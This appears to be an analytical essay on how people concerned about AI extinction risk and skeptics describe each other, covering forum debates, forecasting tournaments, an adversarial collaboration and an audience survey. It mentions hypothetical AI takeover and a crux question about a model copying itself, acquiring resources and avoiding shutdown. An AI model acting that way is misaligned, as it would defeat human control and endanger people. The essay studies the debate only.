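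S.K. replied to the essay with a running commentary, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K. thinks the book's argument is easy to put in a few phrases and does so chapter by chapter: an AI's goals will at best correlate with what its training rewarded, they will be hard to predict, they won't coincide with human flourishing, and the AI would win the resulting conflict. Barnett and colleagues had described the argument in similar terms, so they seem to have stated the thesis correctly.

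They are less accurate about what the theory implies. They write that millions of people use AI every day yet rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone, though the theory "would most naturally predict" that they would. S.K. answers that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so a model that tried would gain nothing. The essay itself quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI is strong enough to win from the time after. A believer wouldn't expect today's chatbots to plot openly, and an impostor who claimed to expect it in an ideological Turing test would probably give himself away. The skeptics can still fairly complain that a theory like this is hard to test.

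When someone reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, readers argued about whether it should have steelmanned the book it criticized. Tristan, a commenter largely convinced by the case for concern, thought the book had put that case badly. He and his friends had also found flaws in its argument, but then repaired them. In his version, a superintelligence that pursued anything short of what people collectively want would be disastrous, and nobody can define what people collectively want. Even a single human who became superintelligent would be dangerous, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. This argument doesn't require an AI to have alien preferences, so the objection that AI misbehavior looks human doesn't refute it.

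Yarrow Bouchard, who had encouraged the repost, replied that Tristan had developed his own view, which Yudkowsky and Soares would strongly reject because the claim about alien preferences is a crux for them. Bouchard added that a critic may assume a carefully written book is its authors' best statement of their view, but agreed that refuting the book doesn't refute the whole AI safety community.

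Each of them is right, depending on whom Barnett and colleagues were answering. If they were answering Yudkowsky and Soares's book, they had no duty to strengthen its argument. But they opened by promising to engage with the people who say their work will destroy the world, and many of those people's arguments don't depend on the book's weakest claim.

Another reader, who respected people on both sides, found the essay interesting but "very angsty." Someone replied that Yudkowsky had provoked that tone, for instance by saying that people who expect human-level AI to take more than 30 years are no smarter than a potted plant. This looks like the spiral Kennedy and Pronin described, in which each side treats the other's hostility as a reason for its own.

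In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio compares attending a conference on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to attending a service in someone else's church. He rejects the suspicion that AI risk is a grift, writing that the AI safety community "is not full of cynics and frauds" but of well-meaning experts. He thinks their belief that AGI is coming rests on personal anecdotes and on faith in scaling laws, the observed patterns by which models improve with more data and computing power. He also thinks people mistake more fluent sentences for evidence of thought.

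So Salvaggio drops one bias accusation and makes another. The people he met would give trends and arguments as their reasons, and none would say they believed on faith. He names and quotes nobody from the conference, so they have little to correct. His best observation is that in policy discussions he has taken part in, people who raise doubts apologize for sounding like skeptics. He thinks the apology makes them more credible. People concerned about AI risk might not accept this description of themselves, but it could still be true, since members of a group don't always notice its social pressures.

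In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, the skeptic who writes as Internet of Bugs promises his "best version of the Doomer argument" and says he will try to suppress his inner skeptic while giving it. He first warns readers that the argument contains huge, unwarranted assumptions. The warning is honest, but a believer would notice it before judging whether the argument was right.

### When the other side checks the account

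Narayanan and Kapoor have replied publicly to an account of their own view. They object to being called "AI skeptics" because they expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but they are skeptics in the sense used here because they find the case for catastrophe weak. Alexander answered their essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. The team expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, which it says would make all of Narayanan and Kapoor's "well it can't possibly do this" calculations irrelevant.

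In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call Alexander's critique a good-faith effort that "mostly talks past us." Their main claim is that AI will affect society slowly, even if its abilities keep advancing quickly. Alexander treats self-improvement as a crux, but they don't, because they think most obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, where a better design wouldn't remove them.

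Narayanan and Kapoor had made some predictions about what AI can't do, including that it won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor had argued at length that biology doesn't fix human ability, because people also think with tools, including AI. Their point about forecasting was that relatively simple tools already let experts extract nearly all the predictive information in the data. After reading Alexander's response several times, they still couldn't work out where he disagreed with them.

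Narayanan and Kapoor blame critics' misreadings of them on worldviews, which they describe as bundles of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that reinforce each other. A critic who takes one statement out of the bundle will find it foolish. This explanation has some merit, but anyone could use it to dismiss criticism by saying that the critic has the wrong worldview. Supporters have misread Narayanan and Kapoor too. Some readers moved toward their view after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5, although the two had never argued that AI's abilities would stall. Supporters who misunderstand a view would be poor judges of whether someone in an ideological Turing test really holds it.

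They declined to answer Alexander point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn. They preferred moderated conversations, which they had held eight to ten times in a year with good results. The *AI 2027* team had also debated them in person, and in July 2025 members of both teams attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

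Four months later, the joint statement *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed 11 points of agreement. The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft from his conversations with both teams, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented them. The *AI 2027* team agrees that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI," meaning systems that can do virtually everything people do just as well, but faster and cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. Both sides say that alignment is unsolved, that companies should be open about safety, and that a secret, rapid leap in AI's abilities would be dangerous.

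The statement gives each side's reasons where the two sides differ. For example, both expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years. Kapoor and Narayanan think high scores are weak evidence that AI can do the corresponding jobs, while the *AI 2027* authors treat scores on some of the tests as evidence that AI will soon automate its own research. At the time, three of the *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI.

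Some of the agreement comes from careful conditional wording, since people who disagree about whether strong AGI is near can easily agree about what would follow if it were. Neither team had to explain the other's reasons unaided, as an ideological Turing test would require. But this is the only account that both sides accepted, and they accepted it because each could correct it before publication.

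A video event organized by Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, came closer to a two-sided test. Boeree explains in *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy* that Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, and Ball, a policy analyst, first debated whether government should regulate advanced AI. Each then had to steelman the other's view and attack his own. The subject was regulation, not how likely catastrophe is, and everyone knew who was speaking. Boeree asked viewers whom they found more compelling, not whether each man had described the other's view correctly.

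More recent events have not necessarily moved toward this format. Shapira (2026), in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, invited people at a June 2026 conference in Berkeley to challenge his case for extinction one at a time. The audience voted on when to replace each challenger, and nobody had to state an opponent's view.

### Which camp tries more often

The table lists these attempts. In the last column, "none known" means that no public response from the people described has come to light.

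| Attempt | Who described whom | Who judged | Response of the side described |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong thread on LeCun | Concerned on a skeptic | Forum users | None known |
| Munk debate cruxes | Concerned on two skeptics | Forum users | None known |
| Shapira's rehearsal | Concerned on a skeptic | Shapira, after the debate | Hanson's answers partly differed |
| Grace | Concerned on possible objections | Her readers | She described no particular skeptic |
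| AI Futures Project | Concerned on two skeptics | The two skeptics | "Mostly talks past us" |
| LeCun on Bengio and Hinton | Skeptic on two of the concerned | Aaronson | Aaronson quoted their words against it |
| Barnett and colleagues | Skeptics on two of the concerned | Forum users | Other concerned people disputed parts |
| Salvaggio | Skeptic on conference-goers | Nobody | None known |
| Internet of Bugs | Skeptic on the concerned | His readers | None known |
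| Kapoor and colleagues | Each side on itself and the other | Both sides | Both accepted it |
| Boeree's event | Each side on the other | Viewers | None known |

The concerned made five of these attempts and skeptics made four. The totals mean little, because nobody has made a complete list and a forum thread is easier to find than a lecture or a private conversation. The concerned more often tried to work out what a skeptic thinks or could say. Among the skeptics, only Internet of Bugs said he would make the other side's case as well as he could. Barnett and colleagues summarized a view to refute it, and Salvaggio was describing a community.

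The results don't support the explanation that would flatter the concerned, that they understand their opponents better. Shapira had read almost everything Hanson wrote about AI and still couldn't predict him. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected Alexander's account. Barnett and colleagues stated their opponents' thesis about as well as any concerned writer here stated a skeptic's, though they misjudged what it implied.

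Habit probably explains more. People on LessWrong argue over whether steelmanning or passing an ideological Turing test should be the norm, and Shapira mentions the test briefly, as something his audience will know. A reader there can ask what LeCun really thinks and get an answer the same day. Skeptics more often publish in magazines and newsletters, whose readers don't expect a writer to pose as his opponents. Forum users also apply the norm to outsiders, as Tristan did to the Mechanize essay, although most skeptics never agreed to it.

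Skeptics have also written less of their case down. Anyone who wants the case for extinction can quote a book written to make it. The reviewer who recommended Grace's list was surprised that he couldn't find a work of similar depth arguing that the risks from superintelligence are ordinary ones, and people have had to piece together LeCun's views from his posts. This difference may explain some of what looks like greater effort by the concerned.

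## What a structured study of concerned and skeptical forecasters showed

People who write about their opponents on forums are self-selected, so how well they do it is weak evidence about either camp as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute instead recruited people who disagreed about AI risk, paid them to argue with each other, and recorded their estimates and reasons.

### The 2022 tournament and its critics

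The institute's first attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, or superforecasters, who are generalists with very good records of predicting near-term events. They forecast dozens of events, explained their reasoning in writing, and could earn money by persuading one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even the most active ones.

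Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how readers explained the gap. Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, wasn't enough time to absorb them. Others suspected the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their worldview.

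Some participants' accounts support both suspicions. Peter McCluskey wrote that he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI advances were hype, so he wasn't ready to explain why he disagreed with them. Another participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question. A third said they had never had a comment-thread conversation that changed anyone's beliefs, and had wanted calls instead. One commenter put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs.

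### Forecasting other people's forecasts

The researchers couldn't pay participants in 2022 for accurate forecasts about 2100, and they couldn't pay anyone after an extinction. They therefore also offered bonuses for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had proposed this method, which they call reciprocal scoring, for questions that nobody can otherwise settle.

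Ordinary scoring has to wait for the answer. In a simple version, a forecaster reports a probability p and pays a penalty of (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If he privately believes the probability is q, his expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

He has no control over the last term, so he does best by reporting what he believes, p = q. Reciprocal scoring replaces x with m, the median forecast of other people, so researchers can calculate (p − m)² immediately. The forecaster then does best by reporting what he expects the others to report. If he expects them to be careful and well informed, his report should be close to his own best estimate of the truth.

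Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked, randomly assigning some forecasters to it and others to ordinary scoring. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a third group that was scored by neither method. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring keeps forecasters careful, but it can't show that their consensus about extinction is right.

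In the tournament, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. The believers' own long-range forecasts were particularly extreme, but their short-range forecasts were not.

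This counts against the concerned, though less than it seems to. A person can know exactly why a superforecaster doubts the case for AI risk and still overestimate how far months of argument moved him. Naive realism would produce that mistake, since someone who thinks the evidence is plain will expect reasonable people to come to agree. The concerned also have far more room for error, unless researchers score errors as ratios. If the true median is 0.38%, a skeptic who guesses too low can miss by at most 0.38 percentage points, while a concerned participant who guesses 10% misses by almost ten.

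The 2025 article offers its own explanation based on bias. It hypothesizes that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be embarrassed by being proven wrong. That could explain why neither side persuaded the other. But the article supports this hypothesis with extreme forecasts and overestimates made by the concerned forecasters, so the evidence that skeptics also favored confirming evidence is weaker.

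### Eight weeks of summarizing each other

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller and much more intensive study, an adversarial collaboration, partly to test whether the groups had failed to agree because they hadn't understood each other. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the results in 2025.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. Staff at Open Philanthropy,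 the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. The researchers looked for people in both camps who could explain their views and cooperate.

Participants read, forecast and argued on a private forum for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, partly because skeptics had more preparation to do. The researchers asked them to read Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk experts from Google's DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. This was a fair response to Alexander's objection about what superforecasters didn't know, but it did less to test whether the concerned group had spent too little time with thoughtful skeptics.

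Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other camp in which the two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls and stepped in a few times on the forum when people became combative. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The participants made forecasts on 33 of them, spending about ten minutes on each, and spent about an hour on each of four more questions developed from the most promising ideas.

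Participants could correct each other's summaries during the calls, but Rosenberg and colleagues rely most on a survey at the end, which asked everyone for each side's three best arguments. The researchers sorted the answers under headings and compared the arguments each camp gave for its own view with the arguments the other camp gave for that view.

### The two sets of arguments

The first table pairs the skeptics' reasons for thinking the risk is low with the concerned participants' account of them.

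| Skeptics' own arguments | Concerned participants' account |
|---|---|
| Many different things would all have to go wrong by 2100 | Several things, many of them unprecedented, would all have to go wrong |
| Killing everyone is hard, and many people could survive | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people isn't |
| Theory shouldn't count for too much without real examples | The arguments are mostly theoretical, with little evidence |
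| People will probably solve alignment and control | People may be able to stop dangerous AI, as they have controlled other technologies |
| There isn't enough evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people | No heading |
| 2100 is too soon for AI that could cause extinction | No heading |

The concerned named four of the six, though the fourth match is loose. Skeptics wrote about testing, restrictions and very good but imperfect guardrails, while the concerned wrote that dangers would appear early enough for people to learn by trial and error. That is closer to the argument from smaller disasters, which a critic might make on skeptics' behalf, than to what most of these skeptics wrote.

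The concerned participants showed some awareness of the points under the two missing headings, but they didn't state either as a skeptic would. Zoe (all the names are aliases) wrote that killing everyone probably requires an AI that "actively wants to kill everyone," which touches on the skeptics' doubts about motive. Two others mentioned how far economic growth would have to depart from precedent, which bears on timing. The omission on timing is serious because the researchers' other questions suggest that timing was one of the camps' main disagreements.

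The second table shows the reasons for thinking the risk is high.

| Concerned participants' own arguments | Skeptics' account |
|---|---|
| Many things must go right to avoid extinction, and many of them look unlikely | No heading |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to transformative technology | Past frequencies are hard to use in unprecedented situations |
| AI is progressing fast and on a steep path | AI has progressed very fast, often faster than people predicted |
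| Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
| Alignment is a hard problem that nobody knows how to solve | Alignment is technically difficult |
| Short-term incentives may make AI companies and others reckless | Incentives may make AI developers less cautious |
| No heading | Powerful, poorly understood technology is inherently risky |
| Seldom given | Even unlikely dangers call for great caution if they are extreme |

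The skeptics named five of the six arguments and missed the first. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary, thought this omission and the dispute over past frequencies captured the difference between the camps better than the researchers' own explanation did. The missing argument reverses the skeptics' first one. Hanson's multiplication makes extinction unlikely by requiring seven things to go wrong. If survival instead required seven independent things to go right, each with a 50% chance, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of surviving. The estimate therefore depends largely on which outcome a person treats as the default. Yael, a concerned participant, listed "Extinction looks conjunctive" for the skeptics and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" for the concerned camp, meaning that each outcome depends on several things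 happening together.

Yael's answer is the only one quoted under the missing heading, so the skeptics may have overlooked an argument that few of the concerned forecasters had made to them. The researchers gave it the same weight in their count as the difficulty of alignment, which several people mentioned.

The skeptics' additions are more revealing. Someone who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe has little need to argue that people should prepare even for unlikely disasters, but a skeptic can accept that argument without raising his own estimate. A skeptic who used it as his main argument in an ideological Turing test might therefore give himself away. The survey may have encouraged such answers by asking for the best arguments the other side had made. Some participants may have chosen the arguments they found strongest, as a steelmanner would, and others the ones they had heard most often.

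### How well this tests understanding

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding of the debate by either group was probably not the main reason they disagreed. They call their evidence against that explanation "moderate" and accept that understanding deeper than the ability to summarize may exist and might take longer to reach. Shapira, for example, could summarize Hanson but not predict him.

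The evidence is also weaker than a pass in a blind test would be. The researchers wrote the headings and decided what matched while able to see both camps' answers, and they set no criterion for passing. Participants saw results during the project and suggested changes to how the researchers interpreted the disagreement, but nobody had to distinguish a real skeptic's argument from a concerned participant's imitation.

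A match between headings also describes each camp as a whole rather than its individual members. If all 11 skeptics gave three arguments each, they gave 33 in total, and a few who knew the other side well could have covered all five headings while the rest repeated the same one or two points. Counting how many of the other camp's arguments each person named would have shown whether understanding was widespread.

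The study did not measure participants' understanding at the start. By the time of the survey, they had spent weeks discussing these arguments with people who believed them, so their answers are good evidence of what they knew in June 2023. Alexander could still be right that many superforecasters hadn't understood the arguments in 2022. If so, the study would show that learning them made little difference.

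Participants had mixed opinions of the other group. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants commented that the other group misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong. The researchers didn't ask directly whether people felt understood, so they can't say how common this complaint was.

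Some survey answers also included accusations of bias. Blake, a skeptic, wrote that the concerned team "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity." When asked for the other side's best arguments, Blake wrote as a concerned participant might, accusing the skeptics of "smug dismissiveness" and of being "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates and slower timelines." (Base rates are the past frequencies of similar events.) Of the published answers, this one comes closest to an impostor's entry in an ideological Turing test. It gets several of the concerned camp's points right, including instrumental convergence, but a judge might have identified Blake as a skeptic by the tone. None of the real concerned participants whom the researchers quote on the case for high risk insulted the skeptics, though one called the leading AI companies reckless.

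An organizer could therefore build a better test from the existing answers by rewriting them in the first person, as Brand and colleagues did, removing remarks about "the other team," and asking new judges from each camp how much they agree with each argument.

### Estimates that hardly moved

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, once at the start and again at the end.

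| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned forecasters became less concerned. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4, which happened outside the study. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, a fifth moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the last gave no reason. Only the fourth seems to have been persuaded on the merits by something in the debate, and even that isn't certain.

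Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. A sixth apparent increase only corrected a typing error. The skeptics' mean estimate fell, but their median rose. These changes are too small and scattered to show that the group moved in either direction.

In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said he thought the researchers could reject the idea that poor engagement explained the disagreement, though he granted that readers might differ. He saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 had not. But the researchers had no group that spent longer, and they had chosen skeptics who still held estimates below 1% after months of hearing the arguments in the earlier tournament. Eighty hours of discussion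 might have more effect on someone who had never heard them.

### What divided them instead

The researchers hoped to find a question about the near future whose answer would bring the camps together. One of the best they found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the two participants they treated as typical, one from each camp, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

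This is partly a matter of arithmetic. If U is an AI-caused catastrophe and C is a positive answer to the question,

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

The chance a forecaster gives a yes answer, multiplied by the estimate he would hold after it, can't exceed his current estimate. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% and would move to 1% after a yes can therefore give that answer at most a 10% chance. According to Karger, the skeptics gave the METR question about a 1% chance of a yes, which would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%. They expected to learn little from the question because they thought a yes was unlikely, even though it would have changed their estimate so much.

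The concerned forecasters would also worry less if years passed without such abilities appearing. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. This describes the disagreement more usefully than either camp's account of the other's motives, because it identifies evidence that both would accept. For most of the questions, though, answers that would inform one camp would hardly interest the other. The concerned forecasters wanted to know about alignment research, and the skeptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that did harm by seeking power.

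The camps were much closer about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for skeptics and 88% for the concerned). Skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause at least one of a wider set of disasters within the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and a collapse in well-being. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. The skeptics' argument that 2100 is too soon, which the concerned left out of their summary, helps explain how a person can consider AI very dangerous and still give an estimate of 0.12% by 2100.

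Some skeptics didn't accept that they were unconcerned. Gus said that skeptics considered a 1% risk high, and another participant wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. The two groups still disagreed widely about the likelihood of even that milder disaster, with the median skeptic giving it 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. But a critic who interprets the skeptics' low estimates as indifference has misunderstood at least some of them.

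Rosenberg and colleagues also think the two camps have different views of how the world works. Skeptics tended to assume that it changes slowly. Concerned forecasters started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, often led to the extinction of other species, and they were more willing to trust arguments with several steps. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether they trust such arguments in general or only about AI, which might be special pleading. Another replied that people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, so their arguments will be longer even if they don't prefer long arguments. Testing both groups on a subject unrelated to AI would help settle this.

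The first commenter then accused AI safety researchers of bias, saying they have a motive to believe they are among the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. The commenter also thought an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to change the minds of people chosen for their record of accurate prediction. The study can't test the accusation, because someone can summarize opposing arguments, or pass an ideological Turing test, and still weigh those arguments unfairly. The claim about the superforecasters' record is easier to check.

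The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts from the larger 2022 tournament with what has happened since. The skeptics in the 2023 study came from this tournament, but the forecasts are not those of the study's 22 participants. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results AI reached on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. One of those results was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025 and to which superforecasters had given 2.3%. Across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no relation to their estimates of long-range risk. Forecasting records so far give little reason to trust either side's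 estimate for 2100.

One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The researchers think the most likely reason is that people would see a change among trusted colleagues as a sign of new evidence. People might also go along with the group. An outsider who saw one camp shift together couldn't tell whether new evidence or conformity had caused it.

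### Adversarial collaboration among scientists

Scientists used adversarial collaboration before the institute applied it to AI, and their experience suggests that agreement is too high a standard. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics, and 29 scholars from 13 projects answered. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, usually because the two sides had to agree on definitions and methods. Still, they generally thought the results were of high quality, and most would do it again. Serious personal conflict was rare.

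When Isch and colleagues asked participants whether they had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers too complicated to count as either. Several said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. One scholar said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Another said the data had supported his own team's model and accused the other team of being "slow to come around."

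The sample is skewed toward good experiences, because nobody who had started a collaboration and given up replied. Scientists can also run an experiment and look at the result together, while the participants in the 2023 study, who disagreed about AI catastrophe, could only agree on which questions to look at in 2030. Even so, the scientists' answers make the institute's result look less like a failure. Two-thirds of scholars who had finished a joint experiment couldn't say plainly that it had changed anyone's beliefs, so eight weeks of discussion with no experiment was unlikely to close a gap between 0.1% and 25%.

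### Who changes their mind

People do change their estimates of AI risk under other conditions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book with Yudkowsky, then spent about 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Kestin and another 13 answering the audience. Kestin asked, for instance, whether models trained on human writing might understand human values better. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming little interference with the companies building it.

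Kestin and Soares could match the two answers of 89 people. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. How many moved, and in which direction, depended on how much they said they had known beforehand. (One more person had known nothing at all.)

| Knew about the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
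| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with people who knew more. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. The 20% in the expert row is only two people, which is too few to show that experts become less worried by listening. But the general pattern fits the institute's studies. New arguments move people more than familiar ones do, and the skeptics had heard most of the arguments by the spring of 2023.

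Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who go to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical. The audience's median estimate was already about 50% before the talk, whereas 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. Some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker was Soares, one of the two researchers. Nobody polled the audience again weeks later, and in other experiments some effects of this kind have faded by then.

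The newcomers may have become more confident because they understood the question better after an hour, or because they had heard a practiced speaker make one side's best case and didn't yet know the replies. Asking them to state a skeptic's three best arguments as they left would have helped show which. A second event with a skeptic as the main speaker would also have helped, since the same newcomers might have moved as far in the other direction.
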